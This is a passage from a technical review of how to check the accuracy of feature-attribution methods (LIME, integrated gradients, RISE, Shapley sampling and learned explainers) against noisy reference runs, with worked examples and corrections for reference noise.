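A LIME reference has to state the whole kernel formula, because even the kernel width can be ambiguous. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) also gives 0.25 as LIME's default width for images, but its weight is $\exp(-s/\sigma^2)$, where $s$ is the number of hidden superpixels and $\sigma$ is the width. For an image with 20 superpixels, half of them hidden, this formula gives a weight of about $10^{-70}$, while Garreau and Mardaoui's gives about 0.5.

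### How many perturbations LIME needs

With up to about 20 superpixels, one can run the model on every masking pattern and solve the regression exactly. Most photographs have more, about 60 on average in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments. Their theorem guarantees convergence, but the required sample size grows as $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{40}$ for 60 superpixels and the default width. This requirement is far too pessimistic, since runs of 1,000 samples already came close to the predicted limits in their tests on handwritten digits.

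Convergence is much slower with the narrow kernel that Tan and colleagues describe. Two of their runs with 16,384 samples had a Jaccard index (the number of features two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either) below 0.4. With 20 superpixels, only about two random copies in 100,000 hide at most one superpixel, and all the others have negligible weight. The penalty then dominates the regression and pulls the scores towards zero.

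Tan and colleagues draw copies in proportion to their weights by hiding each superpixel with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\sigma^2})$. This reaches the same limit with far fewer samples. At $\sigma=0.5$ it hides about 1.8 per cent of superpixels. At 0.25 it hides only one in nine million, so nearly every copy is identical to the original image and the regression has almost no variation to fit. Sampling is unnecessary at that width because, without a penalty, the limit is almost exactly the change in the model's output from hiding one superpixel at a time, which takes $d+1$ evaluations to compute.

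For ordinary kernels, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, propose a test that chooses the sample count during the run. They use a version of LIME that adds features to the regression one at a time, always choosing the one most correlated with what the regression has not yet explained. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two highest correlations after $n$ samples, and $\hat s$ the standard deviation of their difference per sample. The algorithm accepts the first feature only if

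$$z=\frac{\hat c_1-\hat c_2}{\hat s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

exceeds a threshold $z_\alpha$, which is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. The 2 is there because the test asks whether a fresh run would choose the same feature, and that run would have its own noise. If the test fails, the algorithm restarts with about $n(z_\alpha/z)^2$ samples. For example, a difference of 0.02 with $\hat s=0.5$ gives $z=0.89$ after 1,000 samples, so the next attempt uses about 3,400.

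Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. Over 20 runs with 1,000 samples each, ordinary LIME's lists of the top five features had an average Jaccard index of 0.59. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 samples, reached 0.85, and its top four features were the same every time. Fifth place varied between two features with nearly equal influence. A near-tie like this could keep the algorithm running forever, so it needs a maximum sample count.

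The test controls the order in which features enter, so it suits users who only want a list of the top features. A run can reproduce the top five features and still have imprecise coefficients. A reference should also include the standard error of each coefficient, estimated from independent runs as for KernelSHAP.

Repeated LIME runs must all use the same segmentation and filling rule. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) fixes the segmentation and measures the average rank correlation between pairs of runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) runs LIME ten times on each of 100 images and measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard LIME scored 0.889, and two versions that fill hidden regions differently scored 0.852 and 0.723. A sample count that is enough for one filling rule may therefore be too small for another.

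A method can also be perfectly repeatable without converging to LIME's limit. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports a test in which the average Jaccard index was 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1.00 for ITL-LIME, which uses real data rows instead of random perturbations. Its answer can't vary because the rows are the same every time, but it comes from a different regression than LIME's.

### Integrated gradients and the completeness check

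Integrated gradients applies to models with a gradient, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the standard definition, for a model $F$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

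The exact scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property known as completeness. Software approximates the integral with an average over $m$ points on the line, which introduces an integration error. With a fixed grid of points, every run returns the same scores, so repeated runs show no spread however large the error is.

Users often check completeness instead. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed scores and the output difference equals the integration error of the sum. Errors in individual scores can be much larger because they can cancel in the sum.

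Take $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+2x_2-x_2^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the two gradients are $2\alpha$ and $2-2\alpha$. Both average 1, so the exact scores are 1 and 1, and they sum to the output difference of 2. Now approximate the integral with two steps, using the gradient at the end of each:

| | Gradient at $\alpha=0.5$ | Gradient at $\alpha=1$ | Estimated score | Exact score |
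|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The check passes even though both scores are wrong by 50 per cent. With $m$ steps, the errors are $+1/m$ and $-1/m$, which cancel, so the gap is zero for any $m$.

A better test is to double the number of steps and see how much each score changes. For the end-of-step rule, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives an error bound that falls as $1/m$, but the bound depends on how quickly the gradient changes, which is not known directly. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step takes the same amount of computation, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that the error can then fall as $1/m^2$ if the model and path are smooth enough. In the example above, the midpoint rule is exact with a single step. The advantage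 may be smaller for networks with ReLU units, whose gradients jump.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checks both the total and the individual scores. It attributes an image classifier's output to routes through the network, using scores from 512 integration steps as the reference. The completeness error was already below 1 per cent of the output difference at the smallest step counts. At 64 steps, the errors in individual scores were at least 100 times smaller than a typical score. The 512-step scores also have some error. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the measured error is only 12.5 per cent below the true error at 64 steps, but 50 per cent below it at 256.

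Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (*GeoXplain*, 2026) applied integrated gradients to Aurora, a neural network that forecasts weather. With 64 midpoint steps, the completeness gap ranged from 0.02 to 2.97 per cent over nine cases. The completeness check adds the scores for two input times, but the published maps show only the second, so the scores on a map need not add up to the output difference. Methods that weight some parts of the line from baseline to input more than others generally lack completeness, even when the integration is exact.

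### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients gives a feature a score of zero whenever its value equals the baseline value. Black pixels, for instance, always score zero against a black baseline. Expected gradients reduces this problem by averaging over many baselines, which Sarpong and Commey describe as samples from the training distribution. Its target quantity is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

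where each draw uses a random baseline $x'$ and a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The error is now random and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so standard errors and independent replicates work again.

The completeness check is still unreliable. In the two-feature example, with (0, 0) as the only baseline, the scores from a single draw always sum to 2, but each score has a standard deviation of 0.58.

One can also fix a set of baselines and integrate from each with many points. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, used 128 training references. It integrated over 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 points for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Using more points for a few references makes sense if their integrals are harder to estimate, but the study didn't check the result by running all 128 with 2,048 points.

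As with background rows, using 128 baselines in place of a larger dataset leaves an error that finer integration can't remove. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between baselines, that error is typically 0.018. Drawing a new baseline and a new $\alpha$ for each of the 73,216 evaluations would reduce it to about 0.001, assuming that $\alpha$ adds a similar amount of variation.

### RISE and the GeoXplain experiment

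RISE hides random parts of an input and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output. A region scores highly if the output tends to be high when the region is visible. As the number of masks grows, the scores approach the weighted average over all possible masks, which depends on the masks' resolution, the share of the input they hide and what fills the hidden parts.

Koprolin and colleagues use a variant for Aurora. With $M_i^{(k)}$ as the visibility of map cell $i$ under mask $k$, and $S^{(k)}$ as the resulting forecast, the score is the slope

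$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k\bigl(S^{(k)}-\bar S\bigr)\bigl(M_i^{(k)}-\bar M_i\bigr)}{\sum_k\bigl(M_i^{(k)}-\bar M_i\bigr)^2}.$$

In the three-feature example, with each feature visible half the time, the random-masking scores converge to 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the same as LIME with a very wide kernel. The weather masks come from a coarse grid of 18 by 36 cells with smooth transitions, so neighbouring points tend to be visible together. A point next to an influential one can therefore have a positive score however many masks are used.

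Koprolin and colleagues tested convergence by increasing the number of masks from 32 to 1,024. They measured how strongly each map correlated with the final map from the same run, and how strongly maps from independent sets of masks correlated with each other.

| Comparison | 32 masks | 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|
| With the same run's final map | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Between independent runs | 0.06 | 0.68 |
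| With the same run's final map, if the maps were pure noise | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Like a flattening curve, the first correlation is misleading because the final map includes the earlier masks, and at 1,024 masks the map is compared with itself. The last row shows that this correlation would rise from $\sqrt{32/1024}\approx0.18$ to 1.00 even for a method whose maps contained no signal.

A simple model reproduces both of the measured series. Suppose each map is the limit plus random noise, and the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is $c/n$ after $n$ masks. Two independent maps then have a correlation of

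$$r_n=\frac{1}{1+c/n},$$

and a map with $n$ masks has a correlation of $\sqrt{r_n/r_N}$ with the final map of the same run, which has $N$ masks. The value of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies that $c$ is about 480. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.06 between independent runs at 32 masks, and 0.30 with the same run's final map, as measured.

The model also predicts that independent runs would need about 9,200 masks each to reach a correlation of 0.95, and about 48,000 to reach 0.99. These figures are rough because the measured correlations are averages over the test cases, and the noisier cases would need more masks. But 1,024 masks are clearly too few for a RISE reference on this model.

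### Which methods a reference can test

Each of these references can test only methods that estimate the same limit. In the three-feature example, a perfect LIME run at the default width gives A a score of 0.508, and a perfect Shapley run gives it 0.4. If either is used as the reference, the other appears to have an error of 0.108. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is better, and the same applies to comparisons with gradients.

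More samples don't help when a method and its reference estimate different quantities. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measures LIME's error against a reference that includes a constraint LIME doesn't impose. On two of the four datasets, the error was no lower with 100,000 samples than with 500. Methods that satisfied the constraint had lower errors on all four datasets with only 100 samples.

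A separate reference for each method can still show how much of a disagreement comes from estimation error. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five superpixels from LIME with those from integrated gradients, summed over each superpixel. The average Jaccard index was 0.99 for a small network with one hidden layer, but 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier. They used 20 integration steps and LIME's default of 1,000 samples, so noise in LIME or integration error could explain part of the low overlap for InceptionV3. Comparing each method with its own long run would measure these errors, and comparing the two long runs would show how much the methods' limits differ.

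Two methods occasionally share a limit. For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for LIME gives exactly the summed integrated gradients if the replacement image is also the baseline. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a more general case, in which SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same scores. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, while C-LIME fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on such copies. For $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=0$, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, the average gradient and the regression slope are both 3. A long run of either method can therefore serve as a reference for the other if both use the same noise distribution.

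## Scoring a method against an imperfect reference

When a candidate method and a reference estimate the same quantity, any difference between them is error, but some of that error comes from the reference. A tester who ignores the reference's error will misjudge the candidate, to a degree that depends on the score used.

### The usual scores

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the candidate's scores and the true ones. It depends on the units of the model's output, so errors for a model that predicts prices can't be compared with errors for one that predicts probabilities. Thies and colleagues make the error comparable across problems by dividing it by the sum of the squared true scores. This relative squared error is 0 for a perfect candidate and 1 for a candidate that returns only zeros.

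Pearson correlation ignores scale and measures whether the candidate's scores rise and fall in proportion to the true ones. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the features' ranks, so only their order counts. Top-$k$ overlap is the number of features that appear in both lists of the $k$ highest scores, which suits readers who only look at the first few. Testers usually compute a correlation within each prediction and average the results. If they pooled the features of all predictions, the correlation would also be higher for a candidate whose scores are large on the same predictions as the true scores.

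The table scores four candidates for the three-feature example, where the true values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.

| Candidate | Squared error | Relative squared error | Pearson | Spearman | Right top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42, 0.28, 0 | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.34, 0.36, 0 | 0.0072 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0 | 0.0800 | 0.320 | 0.80 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0 | 0.2500 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |

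The second candidate ranks the wrong feature first, although its squared error is 11 times smaller than the third's. The last candidate doubles every reference score, so its correlations are perfect, but its relative squared error is no better than if it had scored every feature zero.

### How reference noise enters the squared error

Let $c$ be the candidate's scores, $\phi$ the true values, and $r=\phi+\varepsilon$ the reference, with error $\varepsilon$. The measured squared error is

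$$\|c-r\|^2=\|c-\phi\|^2-2\,(c-\phi)\cdot\varepsilon+\|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

If the reference is unbiased and its random samples are independent of the candidate's, the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to the reference's total variance, which is the sum of its squared standard errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c-r\|^2=\|c-\phi\|^2+\sum_i\mathrm{SE}_i^2.$$

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) use the same relationship in *Stochastic Amortization* to explain why a network can learn from noisy attributions. The noise adds a constant to the average training loss, so it doesn't change which network has the lowest loss.

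The candidate with scores of 0.42, 0.28 and 0 has a true squared error of 0.0008. A reference with 100 orders has a standard error of 0.02 for both A and B, so its total variance is also 0.0008. The expected measured error is therefore 0.0016, twice the true error. With 10,000 orders, the reference adds only 1 per cent to the true error.

Noise in the reference adds the same amount to every candidate's expected error, so the better candidate still has the lower one, but the ratio between candidates shrinks. A rival with a true error of 0.0080 is ten times worse than a candidate with 0.0008. The 100-order reference adds 0.0008 to both, so the rival's 0.0088 is only 5.5 times the better candidate's 0.0016. A noisy reference therefore makes good methods look more alike, and it inflates the best method's error by the largest proportion.

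The ranking of the methods is also guaranteed only on average. If the rival's scores are 0.463, 0.237 and 0, it comes out ahead whenever the reference puts A above about 0.44, which occurs in about 2 per cent of 100-order runs. Averaging over many predictions makes such reversals rare but doesn't remove the constant.

Noise in the reference affects the numerator of the relative squared error and also increases the sum of squares in the denominator. In the example, the effect is small (0.2508 instead of 0.25). But when a prediction's true scores are all tiny, noise can make up most of both the numerator and the denominator, and every candidate with small scores then gets a value near 1.

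### When the errors are not independent

Shared samples distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose the candidate is a permutation run of 1,000 orders and the reference has 2,000. With separate samples, the measured squared error is on average 1.5 times the candidate's true squared error. If the reference's 2,000 orders include the candidate's 1,000, the measured error averages half the true error, by the earlier formula for nested runs. Subtracting the reference's variance, which is the right correction for separate samples, would then give an error estimate that averages zero.

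The same problem affects correlations. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared two measures of how hard each training image is for a classifier. When both measures came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28, which inflated the apparent agreement. Li and Ni avoided this by taking the two measures from different runs.

A shared bias is harder to notice because more samples don't reduce it. In the earlier example with a poorly chosen background set, sampling converged to 0.425, 0.325 and 0. A candidate that uses the same background rows would appear to have no error, although its scores have a squared error of 0.00125 relative to the population values. Covert and colleagues faced the same risk from shared code when they trained networks on short KernelSHAP runs and tested them against a reference of one million KernelSHAP samples.

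They also derive limits on the damage when only the reference is biased. If $D$ is the expected measured error minus the reference's variance, and $B$ is the reference's squared bias, then

$$\bigl(\sqrt D-\sqrt B\bigr)^2\;\le\;\|c-\phi\|^2\;\le\;\bigl(\sqrt D+\sqrt B\bigr)^2.$$

For the candidate with scores of 0.42, 0.28 and 0, the biased reference gives $D=0.00205$ and $B=0.00125$, so the true error could be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.0065. It is actually 0.0008, but we couldn't determine that from this reference.

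### Two references instead of one

When the reference is unbiased, one can subtract its estimated variance from the measured error. An equivalent approach is to compute two independent references, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and multiply the candidate's deviations from them:

$$\hat E=(c-r_1)\cdot(c-r_2).$$

Each factor is the candidate's true deviation minus one reference's noise. Because the two noises are independent and average to zero, every term that contains noise vanishes in expectation, which leaves $\|c-\phi\|^2$. The product also equals

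$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|c-r_1\|^2+\|c-r_2\|^2-\|r_1-r_2\|^2\bigr),$$

so multiplying the deviations amounts to averaging the two measured errors and subtracting half the squared distance between the references.

For instance, let the two references be 0.41, 0.29, 0 and 0.39, 0.31, 0. The deviations of A are 0.01 and 0.03, those of B are −0.01 and −0.03, and the estimate is 0.0006. If the first reference were 0.43, 0.27, 0 instead, the estimate would be −0.0006. The estimate can be negative even though a squared error cannot. Negative estimates have to stay in the average, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high again.

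These estimates are noisy for a single prediction. With two 100-order references, their standard deviation is 0.0014, larger than the true error of 0.0008. Averaging over 100 similar predictions reduces the standard error to 0.00014, which is small enough to be useful.

Other fields use the same technique. For images with no clean original, *Evaluating Unsupervised Denoising Requires Unsupervised Metrics* (2022) measures the squared error against one noisy copy and subtracts half the squared difference between two others. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) multiplies independent measurements to estimate distances between patterns of activity. With $M$ independent parts of the data, the part of this estimate's variance that comes from noise alone is $M/(M-1)$ times that of the uncorrected estimate. This doubles that part of the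 variance for two references but adds only 11 per cent for ten, so someone who already has ten replicate runs should multiply the deviations for every pair and average the results.

The method needs references that are unbiased and independent of each other and of the candidate. The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed or equally large for every feature. As with replicate runs, the references need separate background rows if the target is the population value.

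### Correcting a correlation

Noise lowers a correlation instead of adding to it. Independent noise in the reference leaves its covariance with the candidate unchanged on average but increases its variance. With many features, the measured Pearson correlation is therefore approximately

$$\mathrm{corr}(c,r)\approx\mathrm{corr}(c,\phi)\,\sqrt{\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi)+\overline{\mathrm{SE}^2}},$$

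where the variance is across features and the bar denotes an average over them. The ratio $\rho$ is the reliability, which one can estimate by correlating two independent references for the same prediction. Dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt\rho$ removes the effect of the noise.

A perfect candidate therefore scores $\sqrt\rho$, not $\rho$, because only the reference is noisy in that comparison, whereas both sides are noisy when two references are compared. If two references have a correlation of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a candidate that scores 0.6 against one of them would score 0.75 against the truth. Neuroscientists call this limit a noise ceiling when they compare models with brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that researchers often mistake the reliability itself for the highest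 possible correlation.

If the candidate is random too, the score can be corrected for noise in both methods or in the reference alone. The original formula corrects for both by dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, traces it to Charles Spearman's work of 1904. The result estimates how well the two methods would agree with unlimited samples. Correcting for the reference's reliability alone leaves the candidate's noise in the score, which is right when users will get that noise too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for both kinds of noise when it compares neural networks' judgements of images with human ratings, using the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities as its ceiling.

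The correction assumes that errors are independent and average to zero for every feature, and that replicates differ only in sampling noise. If the background rows are part of the target but differ between replicates, the reliability is too low and the corrected score for the candidate method is too high.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the correction is only approximate for ranks. This is because rank errors don't behave like added noise. The top feature can only move down and the bottom one only up, so the errors depend on the true rank and don't average to zero. A small error in a feature's score also leaves its rank unchanged if no other score is close, but can move it many places if it is one of many features with scores near zero.

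Even the Pearson correction is risky when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. Li and Ni applied the standard formula to their two difficulty measures in each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation had an impossible magnitude above 1, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the expected squared error of the corrected value can be infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which gives a smaller correction. People testing attribution methods can usually do better by drawing more samples until the correction is small.

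### A text-classification study with a noisy reference

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, show how much these corrections can matter. They explained the predictions of two fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model. One classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other used the MNLI dataset and classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They treated each token as a feature and replaced missing tokens with a padding token.

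Yang and colleagues first measured how consistent each estimator's scores were across runs. They ran each estimator with five random seeds on 500 texts per dataset and averaged the Spearman correlation over pairs of runs. Permutation sampling with 25 orders was the most consistent estimator on Yelp. They then used it as the reference, calling it a proxy for the exact values. They also trained a second BERT model to predict the reference scores directly from the text.

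| Method | Yelp, between seeds | Yelp, with reference | MNLI, between seeds | MNLI, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Learned model | No sampling | 0.61 | No sampling | 0.42 |

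(The sample counts in the first column are not comparable between estimators, because one order needs an evaluation for every token. On Yelp, 25 orders took 184 seconds per review and 8,000 KernelSHAP coalitions took 123.)

Yang and colleagues list the reference's agreement with itself, 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI, as an upper bound. These figures are reliabilities, so the upper bounds for a perfect method are their square roots, about 0.92 and 0.87. Dividing the learned model's scores by these bounds raises them from 0.61 to about 0.67 on Yelp and from 0.42 to about 0.48 on MNLI. Most of the model's shortfall therefore came from its own error rather than from error in the reference.

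The correction changes the assessment of KernelSHAP more. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions was as repeatable as the reference (0.76 against 0.75), so there was little reason to treat one as the truth and the other as the approximation. If both methods estimate the same values, their correlation should be about $\sqrt{0.76\times0.75}=0.75$, and it was 0.74. On Yelp, the expected correlation is 0.73 and the measured one is 0.70. Sampling noise in the two methods can therefore account for almost all of KernelSHAP's apparent error at this sample size. With 200 coalitions, the measured correlations of 0.24 and 0.35 are well below the expected 0.37 and 0.42, so noise alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

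The same figures show how long the reference run should have been. Averaging $K$ independent references raises the reliability to

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

which is called the Spearman–Brown formula. It also works for fractions of a run, and Yang and colleagues' own data provide a test of it. They compared permutation runs of two, three and five orders with the reference, and all six correlations were within 0.04 of what the formula predicts. By the same formula, a ceiling of 0.99 would take about 230 orders on Yelp and 410 on MNLI, or roughly half an hour per text on their hardware. That is expensive for the thousands of texts that they needed for training, but affordable for a test set of 100.

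Yang and colleagues also found that two runs can produce nearly the same scores but rank the tokens differently. With 25 coalitions on Yelp, two KernelSHAP runs had a mean squared difference that rounded to 0.00 but a Spearman correlation of 0.04. For a text with more than 25 tokens, the regression has more scores to estimate than equations, so both runs probably returned scores near zero, in an order that depended on the seed. The scores barely changed between runs but were inaccurate, with a mean squared error against the reference of 0.043, more than six times the mean squared difference between two runs of the reference.

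From this, Yang and colleagues conclude that Spearman correlation should be the main measure. That is reasonable for users who want a ranking of all the tokens, but a method with a higher Spearman correlation can still agree less on the top tokens. On Yelp, two KernelSHAP runs of 8,000 coalitions each shared 3.73 of their top five tokens on average, while two runs of the reference shared 3.41, even though the reference had a much higher Spearman correlation. One possible reason is that permutation sampling has little noise for tokens that hardly affect the output, such as C in the three-feature example, and such tokens make up most of a ranking. KernelSHAP spreads its noise more evenly across tokens.

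The noise formula can also be used to find mistakes in a table of results. Two runs of the Yelp reference had a mean squared difference of 0.00664, so each has a variance of about 0.0033. No independent method, even a perfect one, can have an expected squared error below that variance. The learned model's reported error was 0.0000045, about 700 times lower. The two figures must come from different scales or different sets of texts, perhaps because one average included padding, so we can't conclude from them that the learned model was more accurate than the reference.

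### Noise-corrected scores for training-data attribution

Researchers have taken this kind of correction further for training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. To test such a method, they retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and correlate the attribution's predicted outputs with those of the retrained models. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The reference is noisy because retraining on the same subset with another seed gives a different output. To reduce this noise, researchers usually average about five retrainings per subset.

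Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that averaging $R$ seeds still leaves the Pearson version of the score too low:

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a five-seed score is only about 77 per cent of the true correlation, however many subsets one uses. For two language models, with $\lambda$ of 0.19 and 0.39, it is 98 and 96 per cent. Uncorrected scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

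The correction used by Vary and colleagues needs only two seeds per subset. It measures the variance between seeds within each subset, averages it over the subsets, and divides by $R$, the number of seeds per subset. It subtracts the result from the variance of the seed-averaged outputs to estimate the noise-free variance, which it uses in the correlation formula. The algorithm returns 0 if that estimate isn't positive, and limits the final correlation to between −1 and 1. In their experiments, they also prevented the correction from more than doubling a correlation.

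Researchers normally report the LDS as a Spearman correlation, so Vary and colleagues convert the corrected Pearson value with the formula

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac6\pi\arcsin\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}.$$

This is exact if the predicted and actual outputs are jointly normal. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and sample size, the average departure from the value predicted under normality was below 0.006.

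The correction was tested against scores from separate retraining seeds, so the estimates and the reference shared no training noise. On CIFAR-10, correcting two-seed averages removed much of the bias that remained in uncorrected averages of 20 seeds. The method can also predict the ordinary five-seed score for comparison with older papers. Using two seeds per subset, it matched the accuracy of the usual procedure with two to five times fewer retrainings.

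Most of this applies to feature attribution. The standard errors from a single permutation run can replace the variance between seeds. One subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the reference scores across features, then uses the remaining variance to compute the Pearson correlation. The conversion to ranks is less safe because many attributions have a few large scores and a long tail near zero, so their distribution is far from normal.

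Vary and colleagues also correct a bias in Spearman correlations estimated from only a few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 without it. Feature attribution doesn't need this step, because a prediction's features are the complete set, not a sample from a larger one.

### More inputs or more samples per input

A fixed budget can pay for precise references on a few predictions or rough ones on many. With the two-reference estimator, the total number of orders is $N$, and each prediction gets $n$ of them, half for each reference. The average error over all $N/n$ predictions then has a variance of

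$$\frac1N\left(n\,s^2+4a+\frac{4b}{n}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidate's true squared error across predictions, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the contributions in a single order, $a$ is the average of $(c-\phi)^\top\Sigma\,(c-\phi)$, and $b$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma$. The variance is smallest at $n=2\sqrt b/s$, which doesn't depend on the budget. Once $n$ reaches that value, extra computing time should go to more predictions.

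If every prediction has the same noise as the three-feature example, then with 100,000 orders the candidate's squared error averages 0.0008 and has a standard deviation of 0.0008 between predictions.

| Predictions | Orders for each | Standard error with two references | Overestimate with one uncorrected reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 32% | 1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12% | 10% |
| 500 | 200 | 9% | 50% |
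| 5,000 | 20 | 16% | 500% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 45% | 5,000% |

With two references per prediction, the best choice is to test 500 predictions and compute each reference from 100 orders. A single 200-order reference per prediction would overstate the error by 50% without a correction. Using only ten predictions with near-perfect references avoids that bias but leaves large uncertainty about untested predictions.

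Vary and colleagues prove a similar result for retraining. Without a correction, the number of seeds per subset has to grow with the cube root of the budget, and their error bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$. The correction makes a fixed number of seeds sufficient, and the bound then shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$.

The calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the candidate. If that is high, it is better to use fewer predictions with more orders each. The calculation also applies only to an average squared error. Top-$k$ overlap has no comparable correction, and the one for Spearman correlation is approximate, so tests that use these measures need enough orders to make each reference reliable by itself. A search for the candidate's worst failures needs this too, because with only 200 orders the largest measured errors may come from errors in the reference.

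## What long sampling runs have shown about learned explainers

A learned explainer is a neural network that outputs all the attributions for a prediction in one pass. It does the heavy computation once, during training, and then takes milliseconds per prediction, where a sampler can take an hour. The user sees only the attributions, which give almost no indication of how accurate they are. Most of the evidence about their accuracy comes from long sampling runs.

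### Why a learned explainer needs an outside check

Independent runs of a sampler give different scores when they are too short, so the user has some warning of the error. A learned explainer returns the same scores every time, as integrated gradients does on a fixed grid, so rerunning it does not reveal its error. Retraining the explainer from another seed would reveal some of the error, but not the part shared by all the trained networks.

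Checking the sum of the scores doesn't show whether they are accurate either. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) corrects the sum by spreading any excess or shortfall equally over the features. If a network returns 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three-feature example, the total is 0.15 too high, so the adjustment subtracts 0.05 from each score, giving 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. The squared error falls from 0.0125 to 0.0050, and Jethani and colleagues prove that this adjustment never makes the scores less accurate. But the adjusted total is correct for every input, including those where the individual scores are badly wrong.

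That leaves the training loss. FastSHAP learns without seeing any Shapley values. It draws random coalitions with KernelSHAP's probabilities, adds up the network's scores for the features in each one, and compares the sum with the change in the model's output. For one prediction, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\text{none})-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The exact Shapley values minimise this loss, but they don't bring it to zero when features interact. In the three-feature example, the exact values are off by 0.2 on four of the six coalitions, so the lowest possible loss, $L^*$, is 0.0267.

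Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, used the same loss for an explainer called ViT Shapley and proved that $L-L^*$ limits the estimation error. They state the result as an upper bound on the average distance from the exact values. For a single prediction whose scores have the right total, their algebra actually gives an equality:

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2=2H\,(L-L^*),\qquad H=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}.$$

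With three features, $H$ is 1.5. Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 have a loss of 0.0333, which is 0.0067 above the minimum. Multiplying this difference by three gives the squared error, 0.02.

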